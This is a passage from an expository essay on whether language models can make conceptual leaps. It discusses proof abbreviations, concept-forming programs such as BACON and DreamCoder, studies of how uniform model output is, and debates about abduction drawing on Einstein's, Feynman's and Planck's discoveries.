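A new definition can also shorten a proof. In the 1960s Grigori Tseitin proposed letting resolution proofs introduce abbreviations, new letters that stand for statements made of the old ones. An abbreviation adds no information, since anyone could write it out in full, but it can make a proof much shorter. One example is the fact that 32 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only 30 holes. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, without abbreviations, resolution proofs of facts like this grow exponentially with the number of holes. The complexity theorist Stephen Cook had already found, in 1976, proofs with abbreviations that grow far more slowly.

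Cook's abbreviations describe a rearrangement. If a pigeon sits in the last hole, move it to wherever the last pigeon was, then remove the last pigeon and the last hole. That leaves 31 pigeons in 29 holes, still with no sharing. A new letter stands for "pigeon i is in hole j after the move", and its definition uses three of the old letters:

q(i, j) = p(i, j) or [p(i, last hole) and p(last pigeon, j)].

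After 29 rounds there are three pigeons in one hole, which is a contradiction. The same definitions work for the chessboard, which is the same problem with black squares as pigeons and white squares as holes. Each round triples the length of a statement written in the original letters, so writing out one letter from the final round would take 3²⁹ original letters, nearly 70 trillion. With the abbreviations, each round's letters are defined using only those from the round before.

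Someone still has to think of the definitions. With 108 letters, there are 5,778 ways to abbreviate "x and y" for a pair of them, and about 10³⁷ ways to make ten such choices in a row. Almost all would be useless. A richer language can turn an impossibly long proof into a short one, but the search for that short proof also faces a combinatorial explosion and needs guidance.

In 2019 Marijn Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere had a solver find short proofs for large boards automatically. In *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, they explain that the colouring argument rests on an abstraction that is hard for such programs to discover, and they use a different argument. Two upright dominoes side by side fill the same four squares as two flat ones. If a covering exists, there is therefore also one with flat pairs in place of the upright pairs, so the solver can rule out upright pairs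 without changing whether a covering exists. It can rule out larger patterns in the same way, which leaves little to search.

A stronger rule made this proof possible, without colours or new letters. The rule lets the solver discard arrangements that it could always replace with others. OpenAI's proof about colouring the plane contains a similar step, which replaces any five-colouring with a well-behaved one.

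A sceptic can therefore point to a proof that some results are out of reach for a particular search because every route open to it is too long. Other kinds of search may still reach them. The 2019 solver was also searching, but with better rules, which people had chosen.

### Ready-made representations

In the late 1970s Pat Langley, who worked with Simon, began writing a program called BACON that looked for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rise together, BACON tries their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it tries their product. If a result stays constant, BACON reports a law. Here is how it would handle three imaginary planets, where D is a planet's distance from the sun and P is the time it takes to go around the sun.

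| D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

BACON starts with each planet's distance from the sun, D, and its orbital period, P. D and P rise together, so BACON tries D/P, which falls as D rises. It then multiplies D by D/P to get D²/P, which rises as D/P falls. Finally, it multiplies D/P by D²/P to get D³/P², which is constant. In three steps, BACON has found Kepler's third law, that the cube of a planet's distance is proportional to the square of its period.

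In *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992), David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued that people had already done the hard part of rediscovering Kepler's third law when they gave the program BACON two columns of the right numbers. Kepler spent thirteen years on the problem. He had to decide that distance and period were the quantities to compare, while also considering ideas about musical harmony and geometrical solids. They thought he might have needed only a few hours if he had been given BACON's table and told to find an equation.

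Simon's own work supports them on this. He and Yulin Qin gave 14 people the planetary figures without saying what the figures represented, and four found Kepler's law. Finding the law from the figures is therefore unlikely to be what made the discovery hard.

The objection also applies to the chessboard. Paulson (1996) had the proof assistant Isabelle check the colouring proof and called the exercise "an object lesson in choosing a good formalization". The formalisation was concise, but Paulson chose it. A program can find the colours itself if someone asks it to number the squares so that the two numbers under any domino add up to zero. It sets one black square to 1, its neighbours to −1, their neighbours to 1, and so on. The total is 32 − 30 = 2, but a covering by dominoes would require a total of zero. The calculation takes 62 trivial steps, but a person had the idea of numbering the squares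 this way.

*Detecting Unsolvability Based on Parity Functions*, a master's thesis, applies the same idea to planning problems in general. In the best-known example, the sliding puzzle with fifteen numbered tiles, half of all starting positions cannot be solved. The method looks for a way to label positions odd or even so that the start and the goal get different labels and no move changes the label. A program that does this will find invariants nobody gave it, as long as they have that form.

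Chalmers, French and Hofstadter wanted programs to build their representations while solving the problem. They pointed to Copycat, which Hofstadter developed with Melanie Mitchell. Copycat answers questions such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *iijjkk* change to?" It may first represent *iijjkk* as six separate letters, then regroup them as three pairs and answer *iijjll*. Copycat chooses its own description of each string, but it chooses from concepts its builders supplied, such as "successor", "same" and "group", so the example still relies on ready-made parts, supplied at an earlier stage.

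A milder version of the objection still holds. Every system, like every person, starts with some representation, and what matters is how far it can move from there. BACON could not move beyond its starting representation because it had no way to check whether the columns it was given were the right ones. The 1992 form of the objection fits language models badly, since they start from ordinary text rather than a table prepared for each problem. A separate worry is that this text may already contain the concepts they need.

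### Programs that write their own definitions

Some programs do add to their own language. In 1976 Douglas Lenat's AM started with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets, and altered them in search of interesting ones. It produced the concepts of numbers, multiplication and primes, then stopped finding interesting new ones. Lenat later concluded that AM had done well largely because he had written its concepts in the programming language Lisp, where a small change to a piece of code often gives another meaningful piece of mathematics. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter later explained BACON's success in much the same way.

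DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2021, chooses definitions in a more general way. It solves a batch of small programming tasks, looks for pieces of code that recur in the solutions, and adds a piece to its language as a single command if doing so shortens the combined length of the definitions and solutions. For example, writing out a 12-symbol piece in 20 solutions takes 240 symbols, while defining it once and using a one-symbol name takes 12 + 20 = 32.

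Later searches get shorter too. If a language has 10 commands and a solution needs 30 of them, there are 10³⁰ candidates of that length. If a new command shortens the solution to 5 commands, there are only 11⁵, or 161,051. The search has one more option at each step but 25 fewer steps. When given formulas from physics, DreamCoder first defined basic operations on vectors and then used them to express most of the laws, with a shared pattern for Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

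A machine can judge a new concept immediately by how much it shortens existing solutions, but this test misses concepts that help only with problems nobody has solved yet. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) tries to teach a system to choose better which concepts to pursue. Its environment, FERMAT, lets a program define new concepts, state conjectures and try to prove them. A language model writes and revises short programs that score how interesting a concept is, in a loop much like FunSearch's. With the evolved programs, the system found more of the standard concepts of elementary number theory and finite fields than it did with scoring methods people had written by hand.

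*Discovering Mathematical Concepts Through a Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes a larger conceptual leap. Its agents pose conjectures about solid shapes, try to prove them, and use the failures to decide what to look at next. Given data on polyhedra and knowledge of linear algebra, the system recovered the concept of homology, which mathematicians use to describe the holes in a shape. Historically, mathematicians reached that concept through a long series of repairs to Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid, as they kept finding solids that broke it.

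The researchers in these two experiments already knew which concepts they hoped to see and chose the starting materials accordingly. Linear algebra, for example, provides most of what homology needs. The results are therefore evidence that a program can invent a definition because it is useful, which BACON never did, but weaker evidence that a program can invent concepts nobody has yet.

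## The argument that models only recombine their training text

Many sceptics think language models can never get beyond the human-written text that gives them their starting concepts. On this view, training teaches a model the probability distribution of human text, and everything the model writes is a sample from that distribution. They argue that a new idea lies outside the distribution because nobody has written it yet, so the model cannot produce it.

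Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that agents remain "probabilistic models of human language" and can only produce results by "sampling from within it". They say that letting agents write their own tools does not help, because the same model writes the tools. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, calls language models "stochastic interpolation machines". He grants that they are well suited to linking fields, since their training text covers every field at once. He is doubtful about discoveries like special relativity, which he says required physicists to abandon the framework of 1905 instead of recombining its parts, but he leaves open whether a model could make one.

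Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue more cautiously in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They also accept that models can link fields, but they think a model that has learned the consensus is unlikely to contradict it. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a crystal whose diffraction pattern had five-fold symmetry, which crystallographers considered impossible. He faced years of hostility before winning a Nobel Prize. Bisht and colleagues suspect that a statistical model would have discarded his observation.

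### How unlikely a new idea is

An idea can be within a model's distribution even if nobody has written it down. Most long sentences are new, and models write new ones all the time. At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score s, and each token's probability is its e^s divided by the sum of e^s for all tokens. Since e^s is always greater than zero, every token has some chance, and so does every finite text. Any idea that someone could write down is therefore in the distribution, and calling it "outside" can only mean that the model is very unlikely to produce it.

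The one exception is sampling settings that keep only the most likely tokens, for example those that together make up 90% of the probability, and give the rest no chance. These settings can make an unusual step impossible, but whoever runs the model can change them.

How much an idea's improbability matters depends on how many attempts the model would need to produce it. Suppose an idea depends on several unusual choices, and the model makes each of them correctly one time in ten and gets everything else right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the model needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. An attempt that uses 10,000 tokens costs one cent at one dollar per million tokens.

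| Unusual choices | Chance per attempt | Attempts needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $3,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | $3 million |
| 12 | 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | $30 billion |

Ideas that take five such choices are easy to generate, but almost nobody can generate ideas that take twelve. Nobody knows how many special relativity would take for a model trained on the physics of 1905.

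Someone also has to find the one good answer among the 300,000. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need about 25 working years. Bisht and colleagues note that a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof or reports its errors within seconds. At ten seconds each, a hundred computers could check all 300,000 in a little over eight hours. If the checker can also confirm each choice separately, getting even twelve choices right takes about 120 tries on average.

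### Reward training changes the distribution

The argument is about a model that has only learned to predict text, but companies train their models further with rewards. Franceschelli and Musolesi say a model cannot break with what people already understand unless later training has pushed it away from human patterns. Reward training can do that because it makes steps that led to a correct answer more probable, whether or not people tend to write them.

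Researchers disagree about whether reward training gives models new abilities. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) cites analyses suggesting that it often sharpens solutions the original model could already reach. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites evidence that long training, or training on tasks that combine skills, can bring out behaviour that never appeared in extensive sampling of the original model. It also explains that the dispute is hard to settle because, when a trained model does something that seems new, researchers usually cannot tell whether the behaviour was absent before or just very rare.

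The difference may not matter much for conceptual leaps. Suppose training raises the chance of each unusual choice from one in ten to one in two. The chance of reaching an idea that needs twelve such choices then rises from one in a trillion to one in 4,096, and the cost of finding it falls from $30 billion to about $120. Training would therefore determine whether the idea is ever found, even though a sceptic could call this mere sharpening because the model could already have produced the idea.

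The real limit is that training can strengthen only behaviour that appears in the model's attempts. If a behaviour appears once in a trillion attempts and engineers run a million, it will almost certainly never be rewarded. Engineers therefore try to make the attempts more varied. *ExTra* (2026) describes a method that gives each correct answer a bonus of 1 minus its similarity to the closest earlier answer, so a similarity of 0.9 gives a bonus of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.4 gives 0.6. Wrong answers get no bonus, however unusual they are.

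### Interpolation and extrapolation

Jeannot's phrase relies on a distinction from mathematics. Interpolating means estimating between known examples, and extrapolating means estimating beyond them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, tested whether neural networks interpolate, using a standard definition. Each training example is a point in space, and a new example counts as interpolation if it falls inside a skin stretched tightly around all those points, and as extrapolation if it falls outside.

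When examples have many dimensions, almost every new one falls outside the convex hull of the training examples, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives one reason, which is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its boundary. The outer 5% of the radius contains about 14% of the volume of a three-dimensional ball, but more than 99% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that for points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples, or about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions.

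The same thing happened with real photographs. A trained network turned each picture in the ImageNet collection into 512 numbers. When the researchers used only 10 of those numbers, 90% of the test pictures lay inside the skin around the million training pictures. That dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. The networks still classified pictures outside the skin well, so by this definition they were routinely extrapolating successfully.

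Neural networks can do more than interpolate, in the usual mathematical sense of the word. But this does little to support the view that machines are original, because by the same definition a network extrapolates whenever it recognises a new photo of a cat. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also found that test images lie outside the training examples, but described the extent as "significant yet limited".

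Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that models extrapolate, but think models cannot hyperpolate, which means going beyond the dimensions in which the examples lie. If all the examples lie on a flat sheet, extrapolation goes past its edge in the same plane, while hyperpolation leaves that plane. Imaginary numbers illustrate this, since ordinary numbers lie on a line and mathematicians eventually drew the imaginary ones off it.

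This comes closer to what people mean by a conceptual leap, but sampling from human text may not rule it out. Bombelli reached imaginary numbers by continuing to apply the old rules, and each of his steps would have looked familiar to a reader of algebra. Human text also contains Lobachevsky's geometry and Einstein's papers, so a model trained to predict it learns from many examples of people dropping an assumption and working out what follows. Franceschelli and Musolesi discuss a test in which the training examples have n dimensions and the answers need n + 1, but they concede that designing such tests for every subject would take a great deal of creativity.

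### Tests of what models actually produce

Sceptics have the best evidence for the claim that a model that could produce almost any idea may still keep producing the same few. In *CreativeBench*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested two of Boden's kinds of creativity on 1,859 programming problems. For combination, they had a model fuse working code from different areas into one program and then write a problem that the program solves. For exploration, they took an ordinary problem and repeatedly banned the technique used in the last solution, forcing solvers to find another. They scored each model by multiplying its rate of passing the tests by how much its code differed from the original solutions.

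Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model Wang and colleagues tested, improved at combination but got slightly worse at exploration. It solved fewer than 60% of the problems of either kind. Alibaba's larger Qwen2.5 models were correct more often than the smaller ones, but their solutions were no more novel and sometimes less so. The researchers suggest that larger models fit common patterns more closely, which makes it harder for them to depart from routine answers.

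The dip does not establish a limit on what models can do. The exploration problems involve tasks like sorting a list without the usual command, which is far from developing a new theory, and Gemini 3 Pro dates from 2025. Letting models reason at length before answering also improved their exploration scores significantly, but hardly affected their combination scores.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared the ideas in 11,683 published papers with ideas proposed by nine models. For each paper, the researchers identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it and gave the models their titles and abstracts. Among the human ideas, 12.1% started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. In a closer look at two of the models, "integrate" was the main operation in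 34.2% of their ideas and 2.35% of the human ones. People were about ten times as likely to replace a part of an existing method.

This is close to the opposite of Patel's complaint in 2023 that models made no new connections. They propose connections constantly, but most follow a formula that would fit any handful of papers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because they had one attempt and were told to look for gaps across the papers, while the human ideas had all passed peer review. However, rewording the instructions made little difference, and reasoning at length made the problem worse, raising the share of connecting ideas from one small model, Qwen3-8B, from 49.7% to 71.1%.

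### How alike different models are

Asking several models for hypotheses instead of one increases their variety only slightly. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models 102 scientific papers and asked each for ten hypotheses that would extend the work. They calculated how many distinct hypotheses the models produced, counting near-duplicates as less than one each. On the materials science papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones, and ten hypotheses from ten different models amounted to 3.6. For biology the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

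*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a thousand ideas might each look new compared with the published literature and still follow a handful of templates, which judging them one at a time cannot reveal. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but that ideas from different models remained similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

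Some of the evidence is weaker than it first appeared. A well-known 2025 study of an "Artificial Hivemind" reported that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, nearly all of them compared it to a river or a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the rest included a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. The original study had also used pairs of answers to unrelated questions as its baseline for similarity, which is a very low standard. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas about the same question, and 20% to 32% of those pairs passed the original study's threshold for being alike. The models' answers passed it two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than the study implied.

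Schaeffer and colleagues also note that nobody had asked people the same question, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. D K and Hatzel (2026) did compare models with people in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, and found that stories by ten models were consistently more alike than stories by people. Neither raising the randomness nor telling models what to avoid made much difference.

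The clearest comparison with people comes from a much simpler task. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, including some from the autumn of 2026, for a one-word example of each of 96 categories, such as trees, tools and fruits. He asked each question eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees, while only 31% of the American students in an older study had named oak first. Across the 20 categories with comparable human data, the top answer made up 69% of models' answers and 36% of people's, and models' answers were more uniform than people's in 18 of them. When he asked an earlier group of 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian.

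These results count against the sceptics' explanation. If models only sampled from human text, their answers should be about as varied as people's, but they are much less varied. Parikh also calculated that if the models' answers were chosen in proportion to how often each word appears in writing, the top answer would have an average share of 12%, whereas its actual share was 63%.

Much of the narrowing seems to come from later training. Parikh tested versions of an open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, saved at successive stages of training. The version that had only learned to predict text gave the most popular answer 23% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, the figure was 54%, and later stages barely changed it. Part of that jump came from the model learning to answer questions at all. The early version already ranked the popular answer above its main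 rivals in 68% of categories, so fine-tuning made the model repeat a favourite it had learned from human text.

The GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families have become more conventional over successive releases, but several of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models have become less so. Prompts can also help a little. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, though the number of distinct ideas hardly changed.

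### A tendency that a checker can overcome

Models therefore tend to give familiar answers, and often the same ones, but some results from 2026 were exceptions. Most experts believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the unit distance conjecture, so most of what a model could read favoured them, yet models refuted both.

Both results came from mathematics, where a wrong guess can be discarded with almost no loss. Bisht and colleagues accept that AI can work on its own there and confine their argument to the natural sciences. Their main example is the search for better solid materials for batteries, where making a single candidate can take months and the result may be hard to interpret. A laboratory that can make ten candidates a year cannot generate 300,000 and keep the one that works. It has to rely on the model's first few suggestions, and Bisht and colleagues worry that these will come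 from the families of materials most common in the published literature.

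## The argument that language models cannot form new explanations

A laboratory that can make only ten candidates a year needs an explanation to choose which ones to try. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper presented at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, argues that language models cannot come up with the kind of explanation that starts a new theory. Tom Zahavy is a researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in Lean.

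He begins with a sketch that Albert Einstein drew in a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. It shows a cycle in which a scientist starts with sense experience (E), jumps (J) to the axioms of a theory (A), deduces particular statements (S) from the axioms, and checks those statements against experience. Einstein thought that no logical path leads from experience to the axioms.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called the step up to a new hypothesis abduction, meaning the proposal of something that would explain a surprising fact. Squishy Computer's *LLMs for theory-building* uses a bag of beans to compare it with the two more familiar kinds of inference:

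- Deduction: all the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from the bag, so these beans are white.
- Induction: these beans are from the bag, and they are white, so perhaps all the beans in the bag are white.
- Abduction: all the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white, so perhaps they came from the bag.

Of deduction, induction and abduction, only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Zahavy thinks that models have mastered induction, which he equates with finding patterns in data, and are quickly mastering deduction, but he considers them "structurally incapable" of abduction.

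In the beans example, the reasoner already knows the rule and only has to guess a fact that fits it, like a doctor who sees a rash and suspects measles. Einstein's task was harder because he had to propose a new rule. Zahavy's definition of abduction covers both kinds of guess, but his argument is about new rules, so a model that makes good diagnoses does not refute it.

### How Einstein reached general relativity

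Zahavy tests his claim on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1907 Newton's theory was in excellent shape. In that theory an object's inertial mass, mᵢ, determines how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass, m_g, determines how strongly gravity pulls it. A falling object therefore obeys

mᵢ × a = m_g × g.

If inertial and gravitational mass are equal, they cancel, and everything falls with the same acceleration. Newton used pendulums to confirm that they agree to about one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later confirmed it to one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which turns faster than Newton's theory predicts by about an eightieth of a degree per century. Astronomers trusted the theory so much that they attributed the difference to an unseen planet close to the sun, which they named Vulcan.

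Einstein's objections were conceptual. His 1905 special theory of relativity applied only to observers moving at a constant speed in a straight line, and he saw no reason why those observers should be special. He also disliked having two kinds of physics, one in which Newton's gravity acted at a distance and another in which electric and magnetic effects travelled through fields.

In 1907 the physicist Johannes Stark asked Einstein to write a review of relativity. While finishing it, Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, which he later called the happiest thought of his life. Conversely, if something pulls a closed box through empty space with a steady acceleration, objects that a physicist inside lets go of will all appear to fall to the floor at the same rate. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same, which physicists call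 the equivalence principle. By 1912 he had worked out that gravity should bend light and slow down clocks.

Einstein then needed the mathematics of curved spaces, and his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, helped him with it. They listed what the theory had to do. For example, gravity's own energy had to produce more gravity, and the equations had to reduce to Newton's wherever gravity was weak and objects moved slowly. Grossmann identified the right tool, a measure of curvature called the Riemann tensor, and used it to derive a quantity almost identical to the one in the final theory.

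Then they rejected it because they believed it did not reduce to Newton's law. The geometry was fine, but they were wrong about what a weak, unchanging gravitational field looks like. In 1913 they instead published a complicated set of equations with no clear geometric meaning.

By the summer of 1915 Einstein knew that those equations got Mercury's orbit wrong and could not handle rotation. He had also found a flaw in his argument that no other equations would do. He returned to his earlier idea that the theory should work in every system of coordinates. The mathematician David Hilbert was close to the same goal, and in November Einstein sent the Prussian Academy a paper every week for four weeks. The third explained Mercury's orbit, and the fourth, on 25 November, gave the final equations:

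Rᵢₖ − ½ gᵢₖ R = −κ Tᵢₖ.

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the energy and momentum of whatever is there.

Zahavy concedes that a modern model could have done most of this. He thinks it could plausibly derive the equations if given Einstein's assumptions, and could find the 1913 mistake by dropping assumptions one at a time. He also thinks it could notice that Newton's absolute time conflicts with Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism, much as models notice bugs in code. The only step he thinks a model could not make is the equivalence principle, so his argument depends on how Einstein arrived at it.

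### Why compressing the data would not have been enough

Zahavy's main opponent on this point is Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network pioneer who described discovery as data compression in 2008. In his theory, scientists look for the shortest program that reproduces their observations, and the pleasure of discovery comes from how fast that program is getting shorter.

One common way to score a theory is to add its length to the length of the data it leaves unexplained, with a lower total being better. In 1907 Newton's theory left almost nothing unexplained. Adding Vulcan, a hypothetical planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, would have required only a handful of numbers for its mass and orbit. Curved spacetime required a new branch of mathematics, and for eight years it accounted for hardly any observations that Newton's theory did not. Zahavy concludes that a program guided by compression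 would have kept Newton's theory and added the planet. He makes a similar point about AlphaEvolve, which needs a score to guide its improvements. Einstein had no such score.

Zahavy anticipates the reply that Einstein was compressing the theory instead of the data, by giving gravity and inertia a single explanation. He answers that general relativity looks simple only in retrospect, and that Einstein went through abandoned tensors and wrong equations to reach it. This is a good objection to any search that has to improve at every step, but it doesn't rule out one that tolerates long detours and scores only finished theories. General relativity would score well, since it gives Mercury's orbit without any new adjustable number. The search would still need some reason to choose Einstein's detour over thousands of others.

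Shalyt and colleagues support Zahavy's account of the history. They write that the largest changes in physics often begin where data are sparse or misinterpreted, and they want AI systems that keep a risky hypothesis long enough to test it.

The step from Schmidhuber's theory to language models is weaker. A language model reads physics papers and can look for contradictions between them, rather than shortening a table of planetary positions. If, as Zahavy allows, it could find the contradictions that bothered Einstein, then it would have something to correct after all, in the theories if not in the measurements.

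### What a simulated world would add

Einstein said that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. He imagined being in a box accelerating through space, noticed that it would feel exactly like gravity, and inferred that acceleration and gravity were the same. Zahavy considers this an example of manipulative abduction, the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani's term for thinking by doing. Zahavy says the feeling of weight narrowed down which axioms were worth considering. A language model has descriptions of falling but no physical experience of it.

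Zahavy therefore proposes world models, systems that learn to simulate an environment. He distinguishes video generators such as Google's Veo, which shows a dropped apple falling because unsupported things usually fall in its training videos, from systems such as Google DeepMind's Genie, which lets a user act inside the scene it generates. He thinks a later system of the second kind would let an AI conceptually cut the cable of the lift and see what happens. He limits the proposal to the physical sciences. He thinks mathematics needs jumps too, but that the landscape to explore there is one of formal systems.

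Simulation was probably not the missing part. Newton's laws already imply that loose objects in an accelerating box appear to fall together, so an ordinary physics program would reproduce everything the imagined physicist sees. The new step was to say that no experiment, including one with light, could distinguish the accelerating box from a box at rest in a gravitational field.

No sensation could have suggested to Einstein that gravity bends light. Light crosses a box three metres wide in a hundred-millionth of a second. If the box accelerates as fast as objects fall on Earth, its floor rises in that time by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than a third of the width of a proton. A world model trained on video would not show the bending either. Einstein inferred it by assuming that the match between acceleration and gravity, which he could imagine for falling objects, held for everything. Zahavy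 could still be right that bodily experience made this assumption attractive to him, but that is a claim about Einstein's motivation, not about what the inference requires.

### Other routes to a new theory

Michael Farmer, who described Claude's match between gravitational-wave memory and the distorted images of galaxies, offers the match as a counterexample to Zahavy's argument. Farmer grants that embodiment is one way to reach a new hypothesis and that creatures with bodies invented all the diagrams and notation that models use, but he denies that the reasoner must be in continuous bodily contact with the world. He argues that abduction needs a representation that makes the relevant structure easy to see. A Penrose diagram, for instance, represents an infinite spacetime as a finite figure that shows at a glance which events could affect which others.

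He also has a theory of why Claude's clue was a drawing. Physicists and astronomers draw certain fields as short lines without an arrowhead, because the fields look the same after half a turn and a line with an arrowhead would not. If mathematics forces separate communities to draw the same way, a search by drawing can link subjects that share no vocabulary. He lists cases where this should fail, such as decorative pictures and symbols like the arrow that mean different things in different subjects. He has designed a test with thirty figures, including decoys that look right but have the wrong structure, but has not reported any results.

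Farmer's reply is narrower than Zahavy's claim, because he does not expect his method to propose mechanisms or causes. But it may cover Zahavy's own example, the equivalence principle. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, suggest that the principle might be one of Farmer's identity abductions, in which inertial and gravitational mass turn out to be the same thing. The clue was that the two masses cancel in the algebra. It had been there since Newton, but physicists treated it as a curious fact for two centuries.

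Yong Zheng-Xin replied to Zahavy in an August 2026 blog post. According to Balani and Panda, he pointed out that Richard Feynman found another way to general relativity decades after Einstein, without having to imagine falling off a roof. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, in which particles carry forces. Gravity reaches across any distance, so its particle should have no mass. Its spin, a fixed property that shapes the force, should be 2, because with spin 1 like would repel like, as electric charges do. Such a particle responds to every form of energy, including the energy of gravity itself. Correcting for that repeatedly leads to Einstein's equations.

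Feynman's route shows that general relativity can be reached without starting from the equivalence principle. But he already knew the answer, and the quantum theory he used did not exist in 1907, so his route does not show that anyone would have taken it without knowing the answer. It also depends on the premise that gravity works like the other forces. Zahavy can't easily call that premise a jump, because he classifies proposing a field theory of gravity by imitating Maxwell's equations as "fundamentally a deduction". If imitation counts as deduction, then by his own account much of theoretical physics is within reach of models.

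### Planck and the cost of being wrong

Balani and Panda agree with Zahavy that models cannot make the jump but disagree about why. Their example is Max Planck, who in 1900 introduced the first quantum of energy while studying the radiation inside a hot, closed container. Classical physics gives every possible vibration of the radiation the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. The number of possible vibrations keeps growing with frequency, so the total energy comes out infinite. Planck assumed instead that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant. The average energy then becomes

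hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1).

A vibration has 95% of its classical energy when hν is a tenth of kT, 58% when the two are equal, and about 0.05% when hν is ten times kT. High frequencies therefore contribute almost nothing, and the total energy is finite.

Planck did not need to imagine any bodily experience to do this, so Balani and Panda conclude that embodiment is not necessary for abduction. They think he acted because the error had become intolerable. An infinite amount of energy cannot be dismissed as a bad measurement the way a 2% discrepancy can. Planck later called his move "an act of desperation".

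Patterns in data and borrowed techniques contributed more to Planck's discovery than Balani and Panda allow. Planck had a formula that fitted the latest measurements before he could explain it, and Shalyt and colleagues list that early formula among laws that fit data without an underlying principle. The infinite energy was not called the "ultraviolet catastrophe" until 1911. The quantum also had a precedent in 1877, when Ludwig Boltzmann divided energy into small units to make it countable and then let their size shrink to zero. Planck used Boltzmann's method but kept the units, much as Lobachevsky kept the geometry that Saccheri had rejected. Embodiment still plays no part in this account, so the case against Zahavy still holds.

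They propose that a system can produce a genuinely new axiom only if larger errors make its operations use more energy. They think brains meet this condition because unresolved surprises change attention and metabolism. A language model uses the same amount of electricity whether its answer is right or wrong, so nothing pushes it to abandon a bad rule.

As evidence, they cite Ahmed Gamal Eldin's tests of how uncertain models are about their next token. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters answered every question correctly when recalling established results, but 17% correctly when reasoning about physics unlike anything in its training. Its average uncertainty was almost the same in both cases. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy varied by 33 percentage points across 1,000 questions while uncertainty hardly changed.

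This is useful evidence that those models did not detect when questions were beyond their abilities, but they are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Balani and Panda also present a theorem that a model's uncertainty depends only on its fixed parameters, a randomness setting and the text it has read. They infer that uncertainty cannot depend on whether a question is familiar. This does not follow, because familiarity also depends on the text, so the two could easily be correlated.

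The condition is hard to apply to Planck. He spent years on the work and was reluctant to use Boltzmann's methods, but nobody measured the energy his brain used. If difficulties like these count, models have some too. Reward training makes the steps behind a wrong answer less likely, and an agent whose experiment fails has that result in its context when it chooses its next step. Balani and Panda propose building hardware that uses more energy when its errors are larger, then seeing whether it forms better hypotheses. They have not tried it, and like Zahavy they confine their claim to the physical sciences.

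### Explaining what nobody has written about

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that a language model's output looks like abduction, or inference to an explanation, without being abduction. People who see smoke infer fire because they know that fire causes smoke, whereas a model writes "fire" after "smoke" because the words often occur together in human explanations. This claim is hard to test on real subjects because their explanations are already in the training text.

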